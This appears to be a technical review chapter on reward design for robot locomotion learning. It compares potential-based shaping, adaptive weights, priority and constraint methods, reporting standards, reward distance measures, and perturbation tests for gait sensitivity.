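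## Which reward designs depend less on exact weights?

Several methods replace a hand-set weight with another choice, such as a torque limit or an order of priority. But reward normalisation and Liang and colleagues' speed-dependent energy weight still require the designer to balance the terms. A replacement helps only if it is easier to choose than the weight or if the gait is less sensitive to it.

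### Rewarding progress towards a good state

An ordinary posture term rewards the robot on every step for being upright. Potential-based shaping rewards it for becoming more upright. The designer chooses a function Φ of the robot's state, called the potential, that is higher in better states, and adds

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step. Here s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. In the discounted sum over T steps, neighbouring terms cancel:

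[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the first part shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy faces the same starting states, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount without changing their ranking. A weight of 10 on Φ makes that amount ten times larger, but still equal for every policy.

For example, suppose the potential rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 and then stays there, with γ = 0.99. The robot gains 0.193 and 0.191 on the first two steps and then loses 0.009 on every later step. The discounted total is −0.5, which is −Φ(s₀).

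Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy, as long as Φ depends only on the state and the shaping term uses the same γ as the return. If a fall ends the episode, the code must also set the potential of the fallen state to zero. Otherwise γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the sum, and its size depends on how and when the robot fell.

The proof concerns the best policy, not the one that training reaches. It also means that shaping can't replace an energy penalty, because that penalty is meant to change which gait is best. In the invented example, the trot and the walk would still tie at an energy weight of 0.0015.

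### Ten runs on the MIT Humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained the MIT Humanoid to run. They used PPO with 4,096 simulated robots for 1,000 iterations, and the policy controlled the ten leg joints at 100 Hz. They first tuned a baseline reward of velocity tracking and common penalties, then fixed its weights and added three shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 m, and symmetrical legs that point forwards. One version added these terms directly and another used them as potentials. They trained ten policies with each version and ten with the baseline alone.

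All three rewards led to similar performance on the baseline part of the return. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and finished slightly higher. Its variance between runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. Jeon and colleagues call this significantly lower. But if the returns follow a bell curve, the measured variances of two groups of ten runs with the same true variance would differ by a factor of two or more about 30% of the time.

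Jeon and colleagues added one shaping term at a time to the baseline and varied its weight from 0.1 to 10 times the tuned value. Large weights on direct terms reduced the baseline return, especially when the term rewarded staying upright, since a running robot naturally leans and sways. The return was far less sensitive to the weights of potential-based terms.

The sweep did not compare the two designs quite evenly, because their tuned weights differed. The direct upright weight ranged from 0.5 to 50, and the potential-based one from 0.1 to 10. At a weight of 50, staying upright earns five times as much per step as perfect linear velocity tracking, so a loss of tracking is unsurprising.

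The sweep measured returns, but in the main comparison Jeon and colleagues also observed how the robots moved. Robots trained with the baseline alone tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. Jeon and colleagues think that turning the legs inward helped the robots avoid falling sideways early in training, and that the habit then persisted. If so, shaping may have helped training avoid a local optimum. The two kinds of shaping differed in average body height, which was 0.596 m with direct shaping, close to the 0.6 m target, and 0.639 m with potentials.

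In practice, Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potential made learning unstable. They therefore used F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while PPO kept its discount factor of 0.99. A robot that holds a good posture then no longer loses reward on every step, but the terms no longer cancel completely. In an endless episode, their discounted sum is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The second part is a direct reward for Φ with a hundredth of the potential's weight. If the code multiplies all terms by dt, a potential weight of 1 has the same effect on the best gait as a direct weight of 0.01. But if the code multiplies only the direct terms by dt, which is 0.01 seconds at 100 Hz, the equivalent direct weight is 1. In that case, a tenfold change in the potential's weight could change the best gait.

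The designer still has to choose the potential, including the target height. Jeon and colleagues tested different weights on the potentials, but not different targets.

### Weights that follow a threshold

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, adjust the weights continually during training. Their method, ROGER, needs a threshold τ for each penalised quantity, such as 0.2 radians of body roll. For each moment in an episode, it estimates how large the quantity is likely to get, with a margin of three standard deviations for exploration. With roll and pitch as the penalised quantities, the weights are

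w_roll = (roll/τ)², w_pitch = (pitch/τ)², w_speed = 1 − w_roll − w_pitch.

If the two penalty weights add up to more than 1, the method scales them down to a total of 1 and sets the speed weight to zero. With both thresholds at 0.2 radians and an estimated pitch of 0.05, the weights change with roll as follows.

| Estimated roll | Speed weight | Roll weight | Pitch weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 rad | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
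| 0.10 rad | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 rad | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 rad | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested the method on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60 kg four-legged robot, running each method at least ten times for 500 episodes. They used a rhythm generator whose output layer learned the joint movements, instead of PPO and a standard network. One of the alternatives, CRPO, ignores the speed reward and reduces only the penalties whenever a limit is exceeded by more than a set tolerance.

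| Training method | Final speed | Timesteps beyond the tilt threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | about 0.6 m/s | about 85% |
| Fixed penalty weight | about 0.3 m/s | 3 in 25,000 |
| CRPO | about 0.3 m/s | 0 in 25,000 |
| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 in 50,000 |

The settings of the competing methods came from a grid search, so the fixed penalty was not an obviously bad choice. The paper describes ROGER's speed advantage as 50%, although the rounded speeds imply 100%.

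The physical B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without falling. On flat ground it took short steps and barely lifted its feet. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong explain that longer, higher steps would be more likely to exceed the tilt limits during exploration. The limits probably influence the gait, then, and looser ones might allow longer steps.

They tested stricter thresholds by halving them on a simulated one-legged hopper trained with PPO, which quadruples the penalty weights for the same motion. The hopper took longer to learn but still moved forwards. Because a one-legged robot can't switch between a trot and a bound, the test provides little evidence about gait choice. The B1 comparison used only one threshold, 0.2 radians.

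The choice of units may also act as a hidden weight in ROGER. Its formulas don't include the size of the speed reward, so measuring speed in centimetres rather than metres per second would make that reward 100 times larger. This would change its balance with the tilt penalties unless the code normalises each reward separately before adding them.

### Speed first, energy second

Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, rank task return above energy use instead of setting an energy weight. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy that uses the least energy among those with the best possible task return. It trains two policies together. The first maximises only the task return J, and the second maximises αJ − E, where E is its energy use. When the second policy has a lower task return than the first,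 the method raises α to give the task more weight.

Strict priority for the task can lead to much higher power use when two gaits perform the task almost equally well. EIPO's rule would select Margolis and Agrawal's gait-free policy over their trot because it tracks slightly better, even though it uses 46% more power and many designers would prefer the trot.

Mahankali and colleagues trained the Unitree Go1 in simulation and compared EIPO with PPO at nine fixed energy weights, using three seeds for each. In one task the robot had to run as fast as possible.

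| Method and energy weight | Peak speed |
|---|---|
| EIPO | 2.86 m/s |
| PPO, 0 | 2.12 m/s |
| PPO, 0.0001 | 1.55 m/s |
| PPO, 0.001 | 1.64 m/s |
| PPO, 0.005 | 1.62 m/s |
| PPO, 0.02 | 1.37 m/s |

Raising the weight fiftyfold, from 0.0001 to 0.005, hardly affected PPO's peak speed, which stayed between 1.49 and 1.64 m/s.

EIPO's advantage over PPO with no energy penalty is more surprising, because that version of PPO had only speed to maximise. EIPO's policy was 35% faster, so PPO had not found the optimum. EIPO probably helped by improving the training rather than by defining a better trade-off. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from changing the energy weight during training.

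In another experiment, they used EIPO to train a policy on a wide range of speeds and ran it on the real robot. The robot kept its feet on the ground longer at low speeds and galloped at top speed. They describe the deployed policy's gaits but don't give a count of gaits across seeds.

EIPO still needs a starting energy weight and a learning rate for α. Mahankali and colleagues started from 0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 on rough ground, a 25-fold difference. They report no sweep of the starting weight, so its effect on the gait is unknown.

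### Limits in place of penalties

Constrained training maximises the reward while keeping chosen quantities within limits. In the invented example, a designer could replace the energy weight with a limit on power. With the amble included, the best gait would be:

| Power limit | Best gait | Tracking reward per second |
|---|---|---|
| 140 W or more | Trot | 0.96 |
| 125 to 140 W | Amble | 0.92 |
| 100 to 125 W | Walk | 0.90 |
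| Below 100 W | Stand | 0.018 |

No energy weight could make the amble the best gait, but a power limit of 130 watts does. The gait can still change abruptly, since lowering the limit from 145 to 135 watts replaces the trot with the amble. But the designer can predict that change by measuring how much power each gait uses.

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kg with three reward terms and 11 constraints. Some of the constraints' limits, such as the maximum joint speeds, came from the robot's description file. Others were set in ordinary units, such as an average foot slip below 0.2 m/s.

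One design sets limits on costs such as average slip and enforces each limit by adding log(limit − cost)/t to the objective, where t is a constant. The slope of this function gives the cost an effective weight of 1/(t × margin), where the margin is limit − cost. With a slip limit of 0.20 m/s, for example, an increase in average slip from 0.15 to 0.19 m/s shrinks the margin from 0.05 to 0.01 m/s and raises the effective weight fivefold.

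Only the torque weight changed between robots. The method automatically divided it by the robot's mass, but the researchers still had to adjust it by hand, by amounts that varied by a factor of 30. The scaling rule from the previous section, which squares mass times leg length, suggests why. It gives a ratio of about 760 between an 11 kg robot with 0.4 m legs and the 135 kg humanoid Atlas with 0.9 m legs, while dividing by mass accounts for a factor of only 12.

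Kim, Oh and colleagues tuned their constrained method and a conventional 12-term reward for their quadruped Raibo, then used the same settings, apart from the mass correction, to train ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. The constrained policy tracked velocity about as well as it had on Raibo. The policy trained with the conventional reward tracked poorly and held its hips far from their normal angles, because the posture penalty was now too small compared with the other terms.

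They also doubled the torque and smoothness weights on Raibo. One of their constraints compares each foot's contacts with a prescribed trot and allows a mismatch of up to 25%. The mismatch was 16% with the original weights, 15% with double the torque weight and 14% with double the smoothness weight, so the footfall pattern barely changed. But the constraint prescribed the trot, so this doesn't show that a freely learned gait would change as little. On the Mini Cheetah, changing the prescribed timing produced a pace or a bound instead.

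In a simpler trotting task, a penalty was much harder to tune than a limit, as can be the case. The feet were out of pattern 49% of the time when the penalty on gait mismatch had a weight of 100, and 3% of the time when the weight was 10,000. With a limit of 2.5% instead of a penalty, they were out of pattern 2.4% of the time on the first attempt.

The constant t affects the results, though less than a typical weight does. At a tenth of its usual value, the robot stayed well inside its limits but tracked velocity less accurately. At ten times the usual value, unwanted body motion averaged 0.45 against a limit of 0.35. The footfalls stayed within their limit throughout, with a trot mismatch of 11% to 22%. A second setting controls how far the limits loosen while a policy violates them, and raising it tenfold also let body motion exceed its limit. One pair of values for these two settings worked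 for all seven robots.

### Choosing how strictly to enforce a limit

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) enforces limits by randomly cutting off future reward, with a probability that grows with the violation. Suppose a joint exceeds its 3 N·m limit by 1 N·m, the worst recent excess is 2 N·m, and the designer has set a maximum probability of 0.25. The probability of a cutoff is then 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125, so the robot loses an eighth of its expected future reward. Kordos and colleagues later used the same approach on the Go2.

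The designer sets a maximum probability instead of a weight, and the wrong value can prevent the robot from learning. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set this probability to 1 for every constraint on the four-legged Solo-12, the robot earned no reward. Their successful version used 1 only for collisions and foot forces, and raised the other probabilities from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Across four seeds, the robot trained this way exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. These two settings are too far apart to show how precisely a designer must choose the probabilities.

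The probability also applies to each control step, so its effect depends on the timestep. If the violation above lasts 20 milliseconds, it reduces future reward by 12.5% at 50 Hz but by 41% at 200 Hz, because it then covers four steps.

A limit can change the gait as much as a penalty can, as Kordos and colleagues' limits on air time and foot contacts did.

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward altogether. Every objective becomes a constraint, whose weight rises while the robot violates it and falls while the robot satisfies it. A six-legged robot with wheels learned to stand up this way, but not with any of five hand-designed rewards. Standing up involves no repeating footfalls, so the method's effect on gaits remains untested.

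Other constrained methods keep many hand-set weights. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) lists ten weighted terms for the humanoid G1, including rewards for stride length and knee bend that act directly on the gait.

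## What must be reported and tested before a gait result can be trusted?

Whether a designer uses weights, limits or priorities, other people can check the resulting gait only if they know the settings. They can rerun the original code, write new code from the paper, or test whether the same gait appears on another robot or in another simulator.

### Three ways to repeat a result

Rerunning the code tests whether the researchers' own files produce the gait they described. It requires the exact code version, the configuration the program used, the versions of the simulator and learning library, the graphics card model and the seeds. GPU arithmetic can make even identical runs diverge, so it is fairer to compare sets of runs than single runs. If nine out of ten original runs produced a trot, most of the new ones should too.

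Reimplementing from the paper tests whether the published description is complete and correct. A literal reimplementation of Rudin and colleagues' paper would probably fail, even though it gives formulas and weights for all nine reward terms, both timesteps, the PPO settings, the sensor noise and the range of ground friction. Their table gives a weight of 0.001 for squared joint acceleration. In the worked example for the A1, the squared accelerations add up to 120,000, so the penalty would be 120, while perfect tracking earns 1.5. Even if ANYmal's joints accelerated only a fifth as hard, the penalty would be 4.8. MushroomRL's reimplementation uses a weight 4,000 times smaller. Rudin and colleagues released their code, which contains the actual formula and weight.

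Checking whether the gait also appears on another robot or simulator tests how far the result depends on one setup. Rudin and colleagues retrained ANYmal B, and an ANYmal C carrying an arm that added about 20% to its weight, without changing the reward, and report very similar performance. For the much lighter A1, they say they reduced the torque penalties but don't give the new value. Isaac Lab's torque weight is 20 times as large for the A1 as for ANYmal, so a reader who chose a smaller torque weight based on that description would be doing the opposite. Reporting how much each reward term contributed while the original robot walked would help, because the reader could then adjust the weights until the contributions on the new robot were similar.

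### What the record should contain

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | The number that finally multiplies each term, after timestep scaling and any normalisation, and any changes during training |
| Reward terms | The code for each term, with its thresholds, tolerances and units |
| Combination | Whether the code adds or multiplies terms, and where it clips the total |
| Timing | Physics timestep, control timestep, discount factor |
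| Learner | Algorithm, all its settings, initial exploration noise, treatment of time-outs |
| Robot and simulator | Robot model, motor model, contact settings, terrain, randomisation |
| Software | Exact code version, library versions, graphics card |
| Seeds | Every seed trained, including failed runs |
| Gait | Duty factors and phase offsets for each seed, at stated speeds |
| Contributions | Each term's average contribution per second in the final policy |

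Reward weights can be hard to report correctly because the configuration file in a repository may not match the weights used in a particular run. Zakka and colleagues explain that in mjlab, a curriculum can change the weights during training, and users can override any weight with a command-line flag. Researchers can avoid this problem by having the program save the weights it uses.

The treatment of time-outs is easy to overlook. When an episode reaches its 20-second limit, Rudin and colleagues' code adds the critic's estimate of the reward the robot would have earned if the episode had continued. This raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20%. They note that popular implementations such as Stable-Baselines omitted this step, so two laboratories using identical reward weights could still train differently.

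Sabatini and colleagues found that SAC learned faster and more stably when its initial exploration noise had a small standard deviation, such as 0.15 instead of 1, which keeps the first actions close to the robot's default pose. They also set the range of each action from the robot's joint limits. Both settings affect which motions the robot tries first, so they could affect which gait it learns.

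Incomplete reporting is common in at least one related field, reinforcement learning for driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that only one of ten papers thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and timestep. The researchers had to ask the other nine papers' authors for details.

### Three papers from 2026

Zakka and colleagues make it easy to rerun their code. They name the main terms of the walking reward, state that the code multiplies them by the control timestep, and give a command that trains the humanoid G1 with 4,096 simulated robots. But the main text of their paper gives no reward weights, seeds or footfall measurements. If someone ran the current code and the G1 walked stiffly instead of running naturally, they couldn't tell from the paper whether a different seed or a later change to the code was responsible.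 These omissions are understandable in a paper that introduces software, but they make its claim about the gait hard to check.

Sabatini and colleagues describe the reward much more fully, including the weights for every robot, and release their code. They also report collecting 24 steps from each of 8,192 robots per iteration, or 196,608 samples, twice as many as Rudin and colleagues used. Without footfall measurements, however, it is unclear whether PPO and SAC learned the same gait from the same reward.

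Of the three papers, Kordos and colleagues' paper on the Go2 has the best evidence about gaits, but it too lacks a count of gaits by seed. A table with one row per seed and columns for duty factors and phase offsets would fill this gap in all three.

### What an auditor can infer from a weight list

A list of reward formulas and weights shows what the designer rewarded, including whether any term prescribes a footfall pattern. If one term prescribes a trot, the fact that the robot trots is weak evidence that the other terms favour trotting.

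The list also lets readers calculate nominal trade-offs between terms. With MushroomRL's weights for the A1, losing 0.1 of the linear tracking score lowers the reward as much as adding 0.1/0.0002 = 500 units of squared torque. The robot in the worked example used only 300 units, so even a motion with no torque would not make up for that loss of tracking. The torque penalty therefore probably has little influence on how well this robot tracks its commanded speed.

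These rates are nominal because clipping can remove part of a penalty and the robot's mechanics determine which trade-offs are possible. To rank a trot against a walk, the auditor also needs each gait's total for every reward term, which comes from running the robot. Even these totals don't determine which gait the robot will learn.

Experts misjudge much simpler rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to choose a reward made of just four numbers. The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. One participant chose these rewards per step:

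| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Not hungry | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| Hungry | 0.3 | −1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible. Each step there usually earns 0.3, whereas an agent that goes to the food may become thirsty far from the water and lose 1.0 per step. Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted rewards whose best policy failed the task for at least some placements of food and water. Most had chosen their numbers by judging how good each state was, without considering how rewards add up over time. An auditor can make the same mistake when reading a list of reward weights.

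### Weights fitted to one learning algorithm

Designers usually tune rewards by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of the 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. A reward tuned like this may suit the learning algorithm as much as the task. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it performs better than another reward in the learning setup used for tuning but worse than that same reward across a wider range of setups.

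To test for this, they trained agents on the same grid task with 5,196 rewards, ten agents per reward, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger, then changed one learning setting and ranked them again. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that the experts had written. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

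| Learning setups compared | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C, a related algorithm | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning | 107 | −0.04 |

These correlations may exaggerate the problem. If many rewards work about equally well, chance differences between ten runs will change their ranking and push τ towards zero. The score also covered all of training, so a low score can mean slow learning rather than a bad final policy.

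The evidence is stronger for individual rewards, because Booth and colleagues retested some of them 1,000 times. With one reward, the average score was between 86,653 and 101,922 at a discount factor of 0.8, but between 4,965 and 20,234 at 0.99.

They also report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted their rewards. An expert was counted as overfitting if their final reward did clearly worse than even one of their earlier attempts under any of three standard algorithms. Experts who tried several rewards had several chances to be counted, so the 68% is probably too high.

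The experiments used only this one grid task, so they don't establish how often overfitting happens with legged robots. Sabatini and colleagues' results suggest that it need not be severe, since SAC matched PPO's returns with rewards designed for PPO. But they first had to change SAC's exploration, its treatment of time-outs and its estimates of return, so the result doesn't show that the rewards would work with an unmodified SAC.

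Overfitting can also distort comparisons between algorithms. Suppose a team tunes its reward weights with a new training method switched on, then switches the method off and finds that the robot walks worse. The method may be useful, or the robot may walk worse because the weights were tuned for that method. Researchers should give each method the same tuning budget and report which learning setup they used for tuning and how many reward configurations they tried.

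### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An auditor who wants a single number for how much two reward configurations differ can't just compare the weights, because doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a measure called EPIC. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

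C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where s is the state before an action a, s′ is the state after it, and capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. This step cancels any potential-based shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, and the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

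D ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 for rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor. Such rewards have the same best policy in an endless task, but training may differ between them. For example, EPIC would give a distance of 0 between a reward with timestep scaling and the same reward without it, although the critic may learn more slowly without the scaling.

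EPIC also limits how much return the designer can lose by optimising the wrong reward. If a robot uses the best policy for reward B, its loss as measured by reward A is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖ is the root-mean-square reward over the sample. K is at least 1 and grows if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the sample. This version of the bound assumes a finite number of states. The version for continuous states requires a continuous reward function, which rules out rewards that change abruptly at a contact threshold.

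A bound on lost return does not fix the gait. In the invented example from earlier, the trot and the walk tie at an energy weight of 0.0015. Suppose that, in standard form, tracking and power vary independently over the sample, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 50 watts. The distances are then:

| Energy weights compared | EPIC distance | Best gait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00145 and 0.00155 | 0.008 | Trot at the first, walk at the second |
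| 0.0002 and 0.0014 | 0.098 | Trot at both |

The rewards in the first row are 12 times closer together than those in the second, but only the first pair has different best gaits. Even with K = 1, the bound for the first pair allows a loss of about an eighth of ‖R_A‖/(1 − γ), a typical size for the return. The actual loss from choosing the wrong gait is about 0.3%, so no limit on lost return could reliably distinguish the two gaits this close to the boundary.

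The distance also depends on the sample of transitions. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze that matched the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The distance to the true reward was 0.017 with transitions from random movement and 0.00005 with transitions from an expert. Only a mixture of the two gave a distance large enough to show the problem, 0.397. Policies trained on the altered reward scored −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

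The termination penalty in a locomotion reward could be missed in the same way. If the sample comes from a trained robot that never falls, changing the penalty from −200 to −2 does not change the distance. An auditor should therefore include transitions from early training, when robots still fall.

EPIC does not account for how the robot moves. Its conversion step pairs states at random, so it evaluates transitions that no robot could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this can give inaccurate values for rewards that a neural network has learned from data, because the network was not trained on such transitions. A hand-written formula avoids that problem, but its values for impossible transitions may still have little relevance to walking.

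Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances that take the robot's dynamics into account. One version converts the reward with the help of V, the value function of some fixed policy:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ now follows the real dynamics. It then divides each converted reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. In a version scaled to run from 0 to 1, a distance near 1 means that the two rewards rank policies in nearly opposite orders, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5, so a distance of 0.4 between two walking rewards would mean that they have little in common.

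A STARC distance is 0 only when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees a small loss of return, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and that a large distance means the loss is large for at least one pair of policies. But that pair may include motions that no trained robot would use, such as falling over immediately. Even at a very small distance, a trot and a walk whose returns differ by 0.3% can change order in the ranking.

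Estimation error may be a bigger obstacle in practice. Skalse and colleagues' proofs assume finitely many states. When they estimated distances between rewards for a simulated arm with continuous states, they got 0.90 instead of 0 for two equivalent rewards, and 1.71 for exactly opposite rewards, on a scale that ran to 2. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but errors this large would hide a 20% change in one weight.

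These measures are better suited to checking whether a reward has been rewritten correctly for another framework. If the distance between the two versions on a broad sample is far from zero, their formulas or weights probably differ. In Gleave and colleagues' tests on a simple moving point, the EPIC distance between equivalent rewards was less than 0.001.

### A perturbation test

To find out how sensitive a gait is to the reward weights, an experimenter has to retrain the robot. The simplest design changes one weight at a time, up and down by a fixed percentage. With eight weights and five seeds per setting, that takes 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 runs, plus five runs with the original weights. Rudin and colleagues needed just under 20 minutes per run on one graphics card, so 85 runs would take about 28 hours on one card, or about seven hours on four.

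Eight weights is a realistic number. The worked reward for the A1 has ten terms, but the terms for leg collisions and joint-limit overruns contributed nothing in that example. Leaving them out is a compromise, because they may still affect early training.

The percentage by which each reward weight is changed should match the claim being tested. A change of 20% is reasonable for a claim that the gait survives ordinary fine-tuning. A claim that other laboratories will get the same gait with their own versions of the reward requires at least doubling and halving each weight, since published weights for the same robot can differ by a factor of 20. The experimenter should choose the percentage before seeing any results.

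Changing two reward weights by the same percentage can change the total reward by different amounts. In the worked example, raising the torque weight by 20% changes the total by about 1%, while raising the linear tracking weight by 20% changes it by 15%. A table of results should therefore list each term's contribution to the total next to its weight.

To classify the gaits, the experimenter can run each final policy without exploration noise on flat ground, at several fixed speeds and from many starting states. A script then discards the first few seconds and measures the duty factors and phase offsets. It should average the offsets as angles on a circle, because offsets of 0.95 and 0.05 are both close to 0 but their ordinary average is 0.5.

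The script then compares the offsets with the ideal gaits. A tolerance of 0.1 of a stride per leg keeps the labels from overlapping, since a walk and a trot differ by 0.25 at each hind leg. Anything outside the tolerance is labelled "other", and standing still and falling need their own labels. Mirror-image gaits should share a label. The experimenter should write the script before training starts, so that the results can't influence the tolerance.

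### Reading the results

With five seeds per setting, even a complete switch from all trots at the original weights to none at a changed weight gives only p = 0.008. The perturbation test makes 16 such comparisons, and the usual correction for multiple comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003, so no single setting can be statistically significant.

Smaller differences are much less reliable. If 80% of runs trot whatever the weights, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 16 settings will produce a trot in two or fewer of its five runs. The five-seed test is therefore best for finding weights that may affect the gait, to be retested with new seeds.

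Adding baseline runs improves every comparison and takes little extra time, because all the comparisons use the same baseline. Using 20 baseline runs instead of five adds five hours to the test. If all 20 trot and only one of five runs at a changed weight does, p is 0.0004, well below the stricter threshold.

If all 80 runs with changed weights produce a trot, we can be 95% confident that the average rate of other gaits across the 16 settings is below about 4%. This would support the claim that the trot is generally robust to weight changes of this size, but five runs per setting are too few to show that it is robust to changes in each individual weight.

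The experimenter should also plot the duty factors and phase offsets themselves. If the duty factor falls steadily as a reward weight rises from 20% below its original value to 20% above, the weight probably affects the gait, even if every run has the same gait label.

### When several weights change together

A test that changes one setting at a time can miss a nearby boundary between gaits. In the invented example, suppose the tracking weight is 1 and the energy weight is 0.0011. The trot's lead over the walk is 0.06 times the tracking weight minus 40 times the energy weight.

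| Change | Trot's lead | Best gait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0160 | Trot |
| Energy weight up 20% | 0.0072 | Trot |
| Tracking weight down 20% | 0.0040 | Trot |
| Both | −0.0048 | Walk |

Testing every pair of eight reward weights, with each weight either raised or lowered, would require 112 settings. With five seeds per setting, that is 560 runs, or nearly eight days on one GPU.

A fractional factorial design tests joint changes with far fewer runs than trying every combination. It uses 16 configurations, chosen so that each one moves all eight weights and every weight is high in eight configurations and low in the other eight. With five seeds each, this again takes 80 runs, but the experimenter can compare 40 runs at the high value of each weight with 40 at the low value, instead of five with five. However, if two weights switch the gait only when they change together, the design may not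 identify which two. It also doesn't test small changes around the original configuration, because every run moves all the weights.

Neither design covers parameters inside the reward terms, such as the air-time threshold or the tolerance σ, although these can matter as much as a weight. An experimenter could include them in place of weights that have little effect on the gait. Both designs also use one robot, one simulator and one learning algorithm. A trot that persists through every change of weight might still turn into another gait at a different control frequency.
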